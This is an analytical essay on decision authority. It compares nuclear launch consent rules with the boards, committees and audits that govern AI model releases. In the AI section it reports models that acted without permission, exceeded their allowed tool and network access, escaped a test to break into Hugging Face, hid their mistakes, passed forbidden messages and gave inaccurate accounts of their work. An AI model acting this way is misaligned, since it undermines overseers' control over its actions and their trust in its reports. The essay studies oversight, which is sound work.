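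India gives the launch decision to a political council that the prime minister chairs. Pakistan's equivalent includes ministers and the heads of the armed forces. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for communicating about a launch, but outside experts disagree about whether the president can launch without the other two. China's leaders probably decide through the Communist Party's top bodies, under secret rules. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

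Comparing these states cannot show whether shared authority is safer, because none of them has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and they differ in many ways besides their launch rules.

### What the proposals would change

The best-known American bill, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in 2025, would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike (quoted in Sirota, *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*). Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would instead have two officials certify the order. The House bill *H.R. 8902* (2022) would only require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress. The Arms Control Association describes other proposals, which range from requiring the consent of the vice president and the Speaker of the House to requiring only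 non-binding consultation.

| Proposal | Who acts besides the president | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | A first strike that it has not authorised |
| Betts and Waxman | Secretary of Defense and Attorney General | An order that is not genuine or not legal |
| Representative Scott Peters's bill of 2025 | Secretary of Defense | A first strike that is not valid or not legal |
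| Agreement by the president's successors | Vice president and Speaker | Any order that they think unwise |
| H.R. 8902 | Secretary of Defense notifies Congress | Nothing directly |
| Required consultation | Senior advisers | Nothing directly |

Certification would be a weaker check than consent, because an Attorney General who considered a strike legal but disastrous would still have to certify it. The law allows a great deal in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it would save 170 million Americans.

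The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* suggests instead that several departments give every pre-planned option a full legal and policy review. Officials would do this in the months when they have time to think, but a president could still choose a reviewed option for a bad reason.

### Impulsiveness

The usual argument for requiring consent is that a president may be angry, ill or reckless. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use, and that the war in Iran has increased the danger. Weaver thinks that a launch on an ordinary day is very unlikely, but that there is little protection against a president "being erratic in a war".

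Requiring a second official's consent helps only if that official does not share the president's error. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes a survey in which nearly 3,000 Americans imagined a ground war with Iran. They could continue the war and lose between 100 and 40,000 American lives, depending on the version, or use a nuclear weapon. The most common choice in every version was a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. The respondents were ordinary citizens, but if officials have similar priorities, a second official's consent would often add little. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser who co-authored the survey, still sees little benefit in sole authority when time is not critical. At a minimum, he would require the president to consult widely.

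The second official's independence also depends on which office they hold. Knight-Boyle doubts that a Secretary of Defense would restrain the president who appointed him, and objects that a veto for an unelected official is undemocratic and probably unconstitutional. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* favors elected officials in the line of succession, whom the president cannot fire. This answers the objection about unelected officials but not the constitutional one. A Speaker of the House from the opposing party might also refuse consent for political reasons.

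### Accident

Supporters also expect consent to reduce the risk from false warnings, but officials would probably skip the check if a false warning was convincing. *President and Bomb*, an essay on the certification proposal, mentions malfunctioning sensors as one danger that extra signatures would guard against. However, Betts and Waxman's rule would not apply during an enemy attack, and a convincing false warning would look like one.

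The Markey and Lieu bill might cover this case. It treats a strike as first use unless the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. If missiles still in flight do not count as a strike, the bill would in effect forbid launching on warning, a much larger change than its title suggests.

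More time before launch would address false warnings directly. Dumbacher describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation but the military waits until a set time to carry it out. She expects objections about deterrence to prevent its adoption. Others propose taking land-based missiles off alert. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that in a crisis each side might race to put its missiles back on alert and strike first.

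### Deterrence and speed

Opponents fear that an enemy might attack if it thought the president could not respond in time. This is a strong objection to requiring consent for retaliation, since the second official might be dead or out of reach. It is much weaker against a rule for first use, when nobody has to act within minutes. Knight-Boyle replies that officials would still have to agree on which rule applied, and that arguing over whether an attack was imminent could cause delay and confusion.

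A limit on first use could also worry allies who rely on American nuclear weapons to deter a devastating non-nuclear attack. Whether the threat of first use prevents wars is a factual question, but nobody can answer it by studying how well groups make decisions.

### Would a president obey the rule?

In February 2026 President Trump attacked Iran without Congress's approval, and many Democrats called the operation illegal (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*). *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (War on the Rocks) adds that the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging the president's war powers, and that Congress can enforce its laws against a defiant administration only through funding, oversight and impeachment. All three are too slow to stop a missile.

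Sirota answers that the bill would also affect the officers. An officer who now has to wonder whether an order is legal could instead ask for proof that Congress had authorised it. That is plausible, but it relies on officers being willing to refuse, which is also the weak point of the present system. Blair raised another problem with relying on Congress. A war can last for years, and a president might use an old declaration of war to order an ill-conceived strike.

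Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. That conclusion depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake, which simple arithmetic can make clearer.

### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose a president acting alone orders a launch in 10% of the cases where it would be wrong and 90% of the cases where it would be warranted. A new rule requires two more people to consent, each as accurate as the president. If the three make errors independently, they all consent to a wrongful launch 0.1% of the time (0.1³) and to a warranted one about 73% of the time (0.9³).

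Now suppose that in half of all cases, all three people rely on the same warning display, so they are either all right or all wrong. Wrongful consent rises to about 5% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%). The table also includes a case where errors are independent but each of the other two people has only a 90% chance of being reachable.

| Arrangement | Consent when a launch is wrong | Consent when a launch is warranted |
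|---|---|---|
| President alone | 10% | 90% |
| Three people, independent errors | 0.1% | 73% |
| Three people, half of cases rest on a shared display | 5% | 81% |
| Three people, independent errors, the other two sometimes unreachable | 0.08% | 59% |

The value of the rule depends on how often a launch would be wrong and how often it would be warranted. Suppose a launch would be wrong on ten occasions for every one when it would be warranted. Over those eleven occasions, the rule prevents 0.99 wrongful launches and blocks 0.17 warranted ones on average, so it is worth having unless blocking a warranted launch is at least 5.8 times as bad as allowing a wrongful one. If the two kinds of occasion were equally common, the rule would be worth having only if allowing a wrongful launch were at least 1.7 times as bad as blocking a warranted one.

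The shared display halves both the number of wrongful launches that the rule prevents and the number of warranted launches that it blocks, so these ratios stay the same. A shared source of error therefore reduces the rule's effect without worsening the trade-off.

Deference is more damaging, so the choice of people can matter more than their number. Suppose a reckless president would order a wrongful launch 50% of the time. Requiring the consent of two independent colleagues would cut this to 0.5%. If both colleagues went along with the president in 80% of cases, the figure would be 40%.

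### What B-59 and Petrov can show

People often cite the story of the Soviet submarine B-59 to support consent rules. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships used small explosive charges to try to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and only Arkhipov refused.

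Other submarine commanders doubted Orlov's account and remembered their instructions about the torpedoes differently. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself described a different danger. After B-59 had surfaced, an American aircraft fired past it, and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived.

The claim that a consent rule prevented a launch must pass two hoop tests. Savitsky must have seriously intended to fire, and the rules must have required Arkhipov's agreement. Neither is certain. Arkhipov may have prevented a disaster by persuading a tired colleague. That would support having another experienced person present, but not giving that person a veto.

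Stanislav Petrov's case is better evidence about how people judge warnings than about who must consent to a launch. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when the satellite system showed one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American attack would not have begun with so few missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds probably caused the false alarm.

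Petrov could not have launched anything. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but much of the popular story also relies on Petrov's own memories. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

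Single cases like these can refute a sweeping claim. Petrov's, for example, shows that an advanced warning system can report missiles that do not exist. But two cases are too few to show how often a second person prevents a mistake. People also remember Arkhipov and Petrov because they were cautious and turned out to be right. An officer who talked a doubtful captain into preparing a weapon would be less likely to become famous if nothing came of it. Luck may also have helped. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble* reports on a European research project that found luck had played a role in preventing nuclear explosions.

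### New research on bias in nuclear decisions

The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, is studying some of the errors that a second official might share. Its *Getting Deterrence Right* sets out a plan to research which biases most influence Russia's nuclear choices and what this means for British deterrence. The researchers will map Russian nuclear signals since 2014, interview experts and build a matrix of likely biases. They will then run simulations with the biases present, amplified or removed. If they program the biases into simulated leaders, the results will partly reflect their own assumptions about how those biases work.

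*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a related exercise the network has already tried, a workshop in which each group played the same fictional crisis three times. The first round had ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, false information and cyberattacks, and the third also had AI warnings about points where bias might enter.

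Participants thought that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did, and that leaders fear missing a real attack more than reacting to a false one. Both tendencies would make a second official more likely to approve a launch, but these are participants' impressions, not measured effects. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the last round could have come from already knowing the scenario.

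### An exercise that could count against the rule

Neither project compares launch rules, but a similar exercise could. A researcher could recruit former officials and officers, put them in teams of three, and make one member of each team the president. The researcher would then randomly assign each team one of three rules: the president decides alone, must consult the other two, or needs both to consent. Including the consultation rule matters because a president who has to explain an order may improve it even if nobody can veto it.

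Each team would face several fictional crises. To avoid arguments about values, the researcher would give every team the same written policy, such as using nuclear weapons only if the enemy has already used one. The facts would satisfy the policy in some crises but not in others. Half of the presidents would privately receive extra points for ending the war quickly, because a test with only sensible presidents could not show whether the rule restrains a reckless one. The researcher would measure:

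- how often teams launch when the policy forbids it
- how often they launch in time when the policy calls for it
- how long they take
- whether the other two members look for information that the president has not seen

A separate group would play the adversary, knowing which rule its opponent had to follow. If these players attacked more often when consent was necessary, that would support the argument about deterrence, although attacking in a game has no real consequences for them.

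Suppose the researcher makes the crises hard enough that presidents acting alone launch wrongly 40% of the time, and supporters say consent is worth having if it cuts this by 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit that large when the rule does nothing, each arm needs 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.20² = 94 crises in which a launch would be wrong. If each team faces four of these crises, with a correlation of 0.1 between its results, each arm needs about 122 of them, or 31 teams. The three arms together need 279 people, compared with the 214 experts who played the war game about Taiwan.

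Three results would count against the rule:

- The whole 95% interval for the reduction in wrongful launches lies below 20 points.
- Consent reduces wrongful launches, but the interval for its advantage over consultation lies entirely below a margin that the researcher set in advance. The veto would then add too little to justify its drawbacks.
- Consent blocks more warranted launches than supporters had said they would accept, and the whole interval lies above their limit.

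Slow retaliation would not count against a rule that applies only to first use, unless the delay came from the teams arguing about whether they were under attack.

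## Worked example on who decides whether an AI system is released

The effect of an AI company's committees on model releases should be easier to study than the effect of a nuclear launch rule, because the company usually has weeks to decide on a release and makes several such decisions a year. It is still difficult to study because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, they often change their rules, and outsiders rarely learn who made a particular decision.

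### Who decides now

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that the leading developers' safety policies name the bodies that decide, but that the mechanisms are mostly internal to each company.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds the models. According to the Foundation, a committee of its board oversees safety in both organisations.

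| Body at OpenAI | Members | Part in a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff from several departments | Recommends safeguards |
| Leadership | Executives | Approves or rejects the recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the foundation's board | Oversees the decision |
| Outside evaluators | Groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Test the model but have no vote |

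It is not clear how much power the committee has in practice. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that the committee has "final authority" over releases, but under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the leadership decided. Both could be true if the committee can stop a release but seldom does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the advisory group "may" review decisions, which suggests that it does not have to review all of them. A researcher would need to know whether the committee must approve every release or can step in when it is worried.

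The committee's membership and role have also changed together. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body with a new chair. If releases became safer afterwards, nobody could tell whether Altman's departure from the committee or its new role was responsible.

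Anthropic also has a trust, whose members own no shares in the company. They can choose a majority of its directors but do not vote on releases. Until Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its chief executive and another senior official decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an internal governance body made that judgement. Under all three companies' published rules, people inside the company make the first decision, and directors or trustees mainly supervise.

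### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In the most famous decision by an AI company's board, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later the company announced his return.

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Sutskever and the three outsiders, as a majority, could therefore legally dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board.

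The board's *composition* helps explain why the dismissal was possible. Three directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them. The four directors who acted were a majority of the remaining six, but on the earlier board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote.

*Process* may explain why the decision met so much resistance. The directors gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, almost no warning and gave the staff no detailed reasons. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

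*Outside pressure* is the best explanation for the reversal. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter. The same four directors controlled the board when it dismissed Altman and when it agreed to take him back, so a change of membership cannot explain the reversal. Of the four, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

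It is harder to know whether a better process would have kept the decision from being reversed. If the directors had shown their evidence to senior staff beforehand, fewer people might have signed the letter. But someone might also have warned Altman, and employees would still have had a financial reason to sign because they had shares to sell.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that employees can make a company follow its ethics board by threatening to resign, even when the board has no legal power. In November 2023, employees used the same threat to defeat a board that had legal power, so a researcher who looked only at the bylaws would have greatly overestimated the directors' power.

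The episode provides little evidence about how boards judge AI models. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. More relevantly, Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If that is right, the board could not have supervised that release, whoever its members were.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

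In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision looks like a safety process working as intended. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

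The model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the user's instructions. Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without knowing where OpenAI had set that bar, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was obvious or close.

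None of these reports names the person or committee that made the decision. Even if OpenAI's committees were involved, other events that summer could also have influenced it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and broke into the software platform Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training and says that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework |
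| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | News that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is joining the foundation's board and its safety committee |
| 12–13 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development, and Altman supports him |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes reports on six cases of unexpected model behaviour |
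| 20 September | Another model gets around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI later pauses work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI shelved the model less than three weeks after the news of the appointment of Christiano, a prominent critic of the industry's safeguards. His appointment might explain the decision, which would support the view that composition matters, but the training incident, the public criticism and the failed tests could each have led to the same decision without him. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

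OpenAI's structure was nearly the same when it released GPT-6 Astra as when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the structure alone cannot explain why it released one model and not the other, though the test results might. OpenAI took extra time over GPT-6 Astra too, which a supporter of the committee structure could cite in its defense. But a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", so the same incident affected both decisions.

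The company also had commercial reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Another scandal could have put off investors, although a delayed product could have too. OpenAI was still releasing other models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

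The case is weak evidence about whether the committees matter. Suppose OpenAI would shelve a model with these test results 90% of the time if its committees make a difference, and that executives under so much pressure would still shelve it 80% of the time if they don't. Someone who was 50% confident that the committees matter should now be about 53% confident (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

A case where the executives wanted to release a model and the committee stopped them would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's records could contain one, for example if the executives cancelled a draft approval after the committee objected in writing.

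### Proposals for better boards

Schuett and colleagues set out the choices a company faces when it creates an *ethics board*, a group meant to promote ethical behaviour by the company. They discuss the board's duties, legal structure, members, voting rules and resources. They rely on examples and reasoning, and do not test whether any design leads to safer releases.

Two of the examples are failures. Google's problem began with the membership of its advisory council, which it closed a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. The other failure began with procedure, when Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

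In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was apparently the only ethics board whose decisions were binding. It rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, so the company cannot easily threaten its budget after an unwelcome ruling. The board can correct a mistake by restoring a post, but a company may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

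A binding decision also has limits. An outside board could make a contract with the company, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the board could not physically force the company to obey. At worst, the company would be liable for breaking the contract, which it might accept if releasing the model was valuable enough.

They also warn that a high voting threshold can make a board slow to act. Whether this is dangerous depends on what happens when the board does nothing. If a release needs approval from eight of ten members, a divided board blocks it, but if eight members must object to stop it, a divided board lets it through. A proposal for a "supermajority" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether those votes are needed to approve a release or to stop it.

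Other safety staff might also become less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. Suppose a company's safety team finds 80% of serious faults, and a new board finds half of those that remain. Together they find 90%. But if the team relaxes and finds only 60%, the total falls back to 80% (60% + half of 40%), and the board has added nothing. A test of a board should therefore count the faults found by the whole process, not just those found by the board.

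Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a stronger body for a different situation, where the US government builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental tasks). Her main model for choosing the members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

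That nuclear board can only make recommendations, and the Department of Energy may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI board with binding powers, closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The project's engineers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board would vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. The project would need a supermajority each time to proceed.

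The division of seats and the number of votes needed would affect who has a veto. If such a board had five members and needed four votes, a party with three seats could not approve a step alone. That would protect against one party's errors but also let two members block a project for political reasons.

Hastings-Woodhouse based the proposal on interviews with experts and on precedents from other fields. The precedents show that a government can set up such a board, but not that the board would make good decisions about AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) lists several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has many more uses, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree more about the risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because researchers can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

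### Expertise, capture and speed

A board of experts needs an agreed way to recognise an expert. Nuclear safety has one, but Hastings-Woodhouse admits that AI safety does not. In a survey she cites, most of 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas tended to see more danger. Choosing members who know these ideas may therefore produce a more worried board, and if that board rejected more AI systems, this would not prove that its judgement was better.

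The second objection is *capture*, in which a company gains too much influence over the people meant to check it. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, and the foundation says he will stay out of all the center's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. His recusal addresses one conflict of interest, but the government loses his expertise in that work. A rule against former employees would remove more conflicts but leave even fewer people to choose from.

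A board can also lose its independence if the company controls what information it receives. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may hide an important result in a long document or deliver it late. They recommend checking several sources, including internal auditors and whistleblowers. Using several sources may matter more than adding another independent member, because a new member who reads the same selective briefing will make the same errors.

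Speed is a weaker objection to having a board decide than it seems, because stopping a model and allowing it to continue are separate decisions. In the incident of 20 September, Mint reports, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours. That was too little time for a committee to hold a useful meeting. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any engineer halt training at once and require more senior approval the longer the halt lasted. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI paused for 11 days after the incident, which would have given a board plenty of time to consider whether training should resume.

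Competition is a harder problem, because a company that waits for its board may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without them. In that case, even a board that enforces the policy perfectly would approve a riskier release.

### The changes of 2026 as tests

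Three changes announced in 2026 could in principle show whether outside scrutiny improves decisions. None of them is a good experiment as it stands.

The first is a pair of pledges that ANI reported in September. Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would change the information that decision makers receive, but not who votes. Both companies volunteered, and both had just been through a summer of incidents. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so the question is whether evaluators who work inside a company add anything to those who test a model from outside.

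The second is a White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. All six companies signed on the same day, so researchers cannot compare early adopters with late ones. OpenAI already had a board committee, so that part of the accord may have changed nothing there. The companies that keep the promise may also be those that would have been careful without it.

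The third change is compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 for AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Researchers often use such thresholds to estimate a rule's effect. If companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, any difference in their safety is probably due to the rule.

This only works if enough companies are near the line. Suppose there are three on each side, which is optimistic, and the three audited companies have the three best safety records. If the audits did nothing, this would happen by chance one time in 20, and the audited companies would have the three worst records just as often. A result this extreme in either direction therefore has a 10% probability, so even a perfect separation would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

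Companies above and below the revenue threshold may also differ in ways other than the audits. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act imposes extra duties on developers with revenue above the same $500 million. A company that crosses the threshold becomes subject to both laws, so a comparison would mix the effect of the audits with the effect of California's rules. A fast-growing company might also spend only a few months near the threshold, and one that wanted to avoid the audits might delay some of its revenue.

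Comparing the years before and after 2028 would be no better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes tighter monitoring and safeguards that OpenAI was already introducing in August 2026. If OpenAI's record improves by 2029, those measures may be the reason, not the audits. If it gets worse, the audits may still have helped, but too little to offset the growing danger of the models.

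### AI incidents as precursor events

Researchers could count incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but here too changes in reporting could hide a change in risk.

OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour in September 2026. The first six described a model that hid its mistakes and others that used a software repository to pass messages they were not supposed to exchange. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others reported them. OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Comparing companies is also difficult. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, and that the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

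Incidents that outsiders discover independently can help correct the count. Suppose OpenAI discloses 20 incidents in a year, and outsiders find ten, four of which are among the 20. OpenAI then seems to disclose about 40% of incidents, which suggests a total of 50 (20 ÷ 0.4). The next year it discloses 40, including eight of the ten that outsiders find. Disclosures have doubled, but the estimated total is still 50 (40 ÷ 0.8).

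This method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find any incident, but they are more likely to notice a model that attacks a public website than one that misbehaves on a private server. The estimate is therefore more reliable for incidents that affect other organisations.

A public database can count a precaution as a danger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (OECD, 2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, covers OpenAI's decision to pause work on GPT-6 Astra. If a new committee paused more projects, the number of entries might rise even as the danger fell.

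### What to record before 2028

The audits begin in 2028, so researchers can still measure what happens without them. The companies, or an independent body that can keep secrets, should start recording the following now.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every model that the company considered releasing, including those it shelved | A list of released models would leave out the cases in which the process stopped one |
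| Each member's private judgement before the meeting | It shows whether the discussion changed anyone's mind |
| The executives' provisional decision before they read an outside report | It shows whether the evaluator or auditor changed the decision |
| The required test scores, fixed before the tests | Executives cannot then lower the bar for a model they want to release |
| Each incident's date, seriousness, discoverer and date of disclosure | It separates a change in behaviour from a change in reporting |
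| How many hours the models worked, and with what access | Ten incidents in a million hours are less worrying than ten in a thousand |

Some of this should already exist. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes disclosure deadlines of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Researchers could check how often OpenAI meets these deadlines, but they would need to know when an employee first reported each incident, because a company could appear punctual by counting from a later date.

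Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies say in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. Such a registry would also help researchers study release decisions. If a company had written in 2027 that it would withhold any model that concealed its actions, and then released one that did, researchers would know what standard it had meant to follow.

### A result that would count against the audits

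A fairer test would compare audited and unaudited work within the same companies. It could use the planted-error method described earlier, with safety files that each describe one safeguard. Researchers would randomly select some of the faulty files and some of the sound ones to go to an auditor first. The company's usual decision body would then judge all the files.

Suppose decision bodies catch half of the faults without an audit, and supporters say the audits are worth having if they raise that share by 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit that large when the audits do nothing, researchers need 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.20² = 98 faulty files in each arm. Seven companies could each review 14 faulty files with an audit and 14 without. Because each company contributes equally to both arms, a careful company would not make the audits look better than they are.

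The claim would fail if the whole 95% interval for the improvement lay below 20 points. It would also fail if the audits led companies to wrongly reject more files than supporters had said was acceptable. If the auditors found most of the faults but the executives approved the files anyway, the audits would have failed because nobody had to act on them. Supporters could then argue for binding audits, but that would be a new claim.

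They might also reply that audits work mainly by making engineers more careful beforehand, which this exercise would not measure. That objection is reasonable if they make it before seeing the results, and it can be tested. Each January, Illinois could randomly exempt some parts of each company's safety work from that year's audit and tell the company which ones. At the end of the year, before the auditors began, independent specialists would look for real faults in both the exempt parts and the rest. If the prospect of an audit makes engineers more careful, the specialists should find fewer faults in the parts due to be audited.
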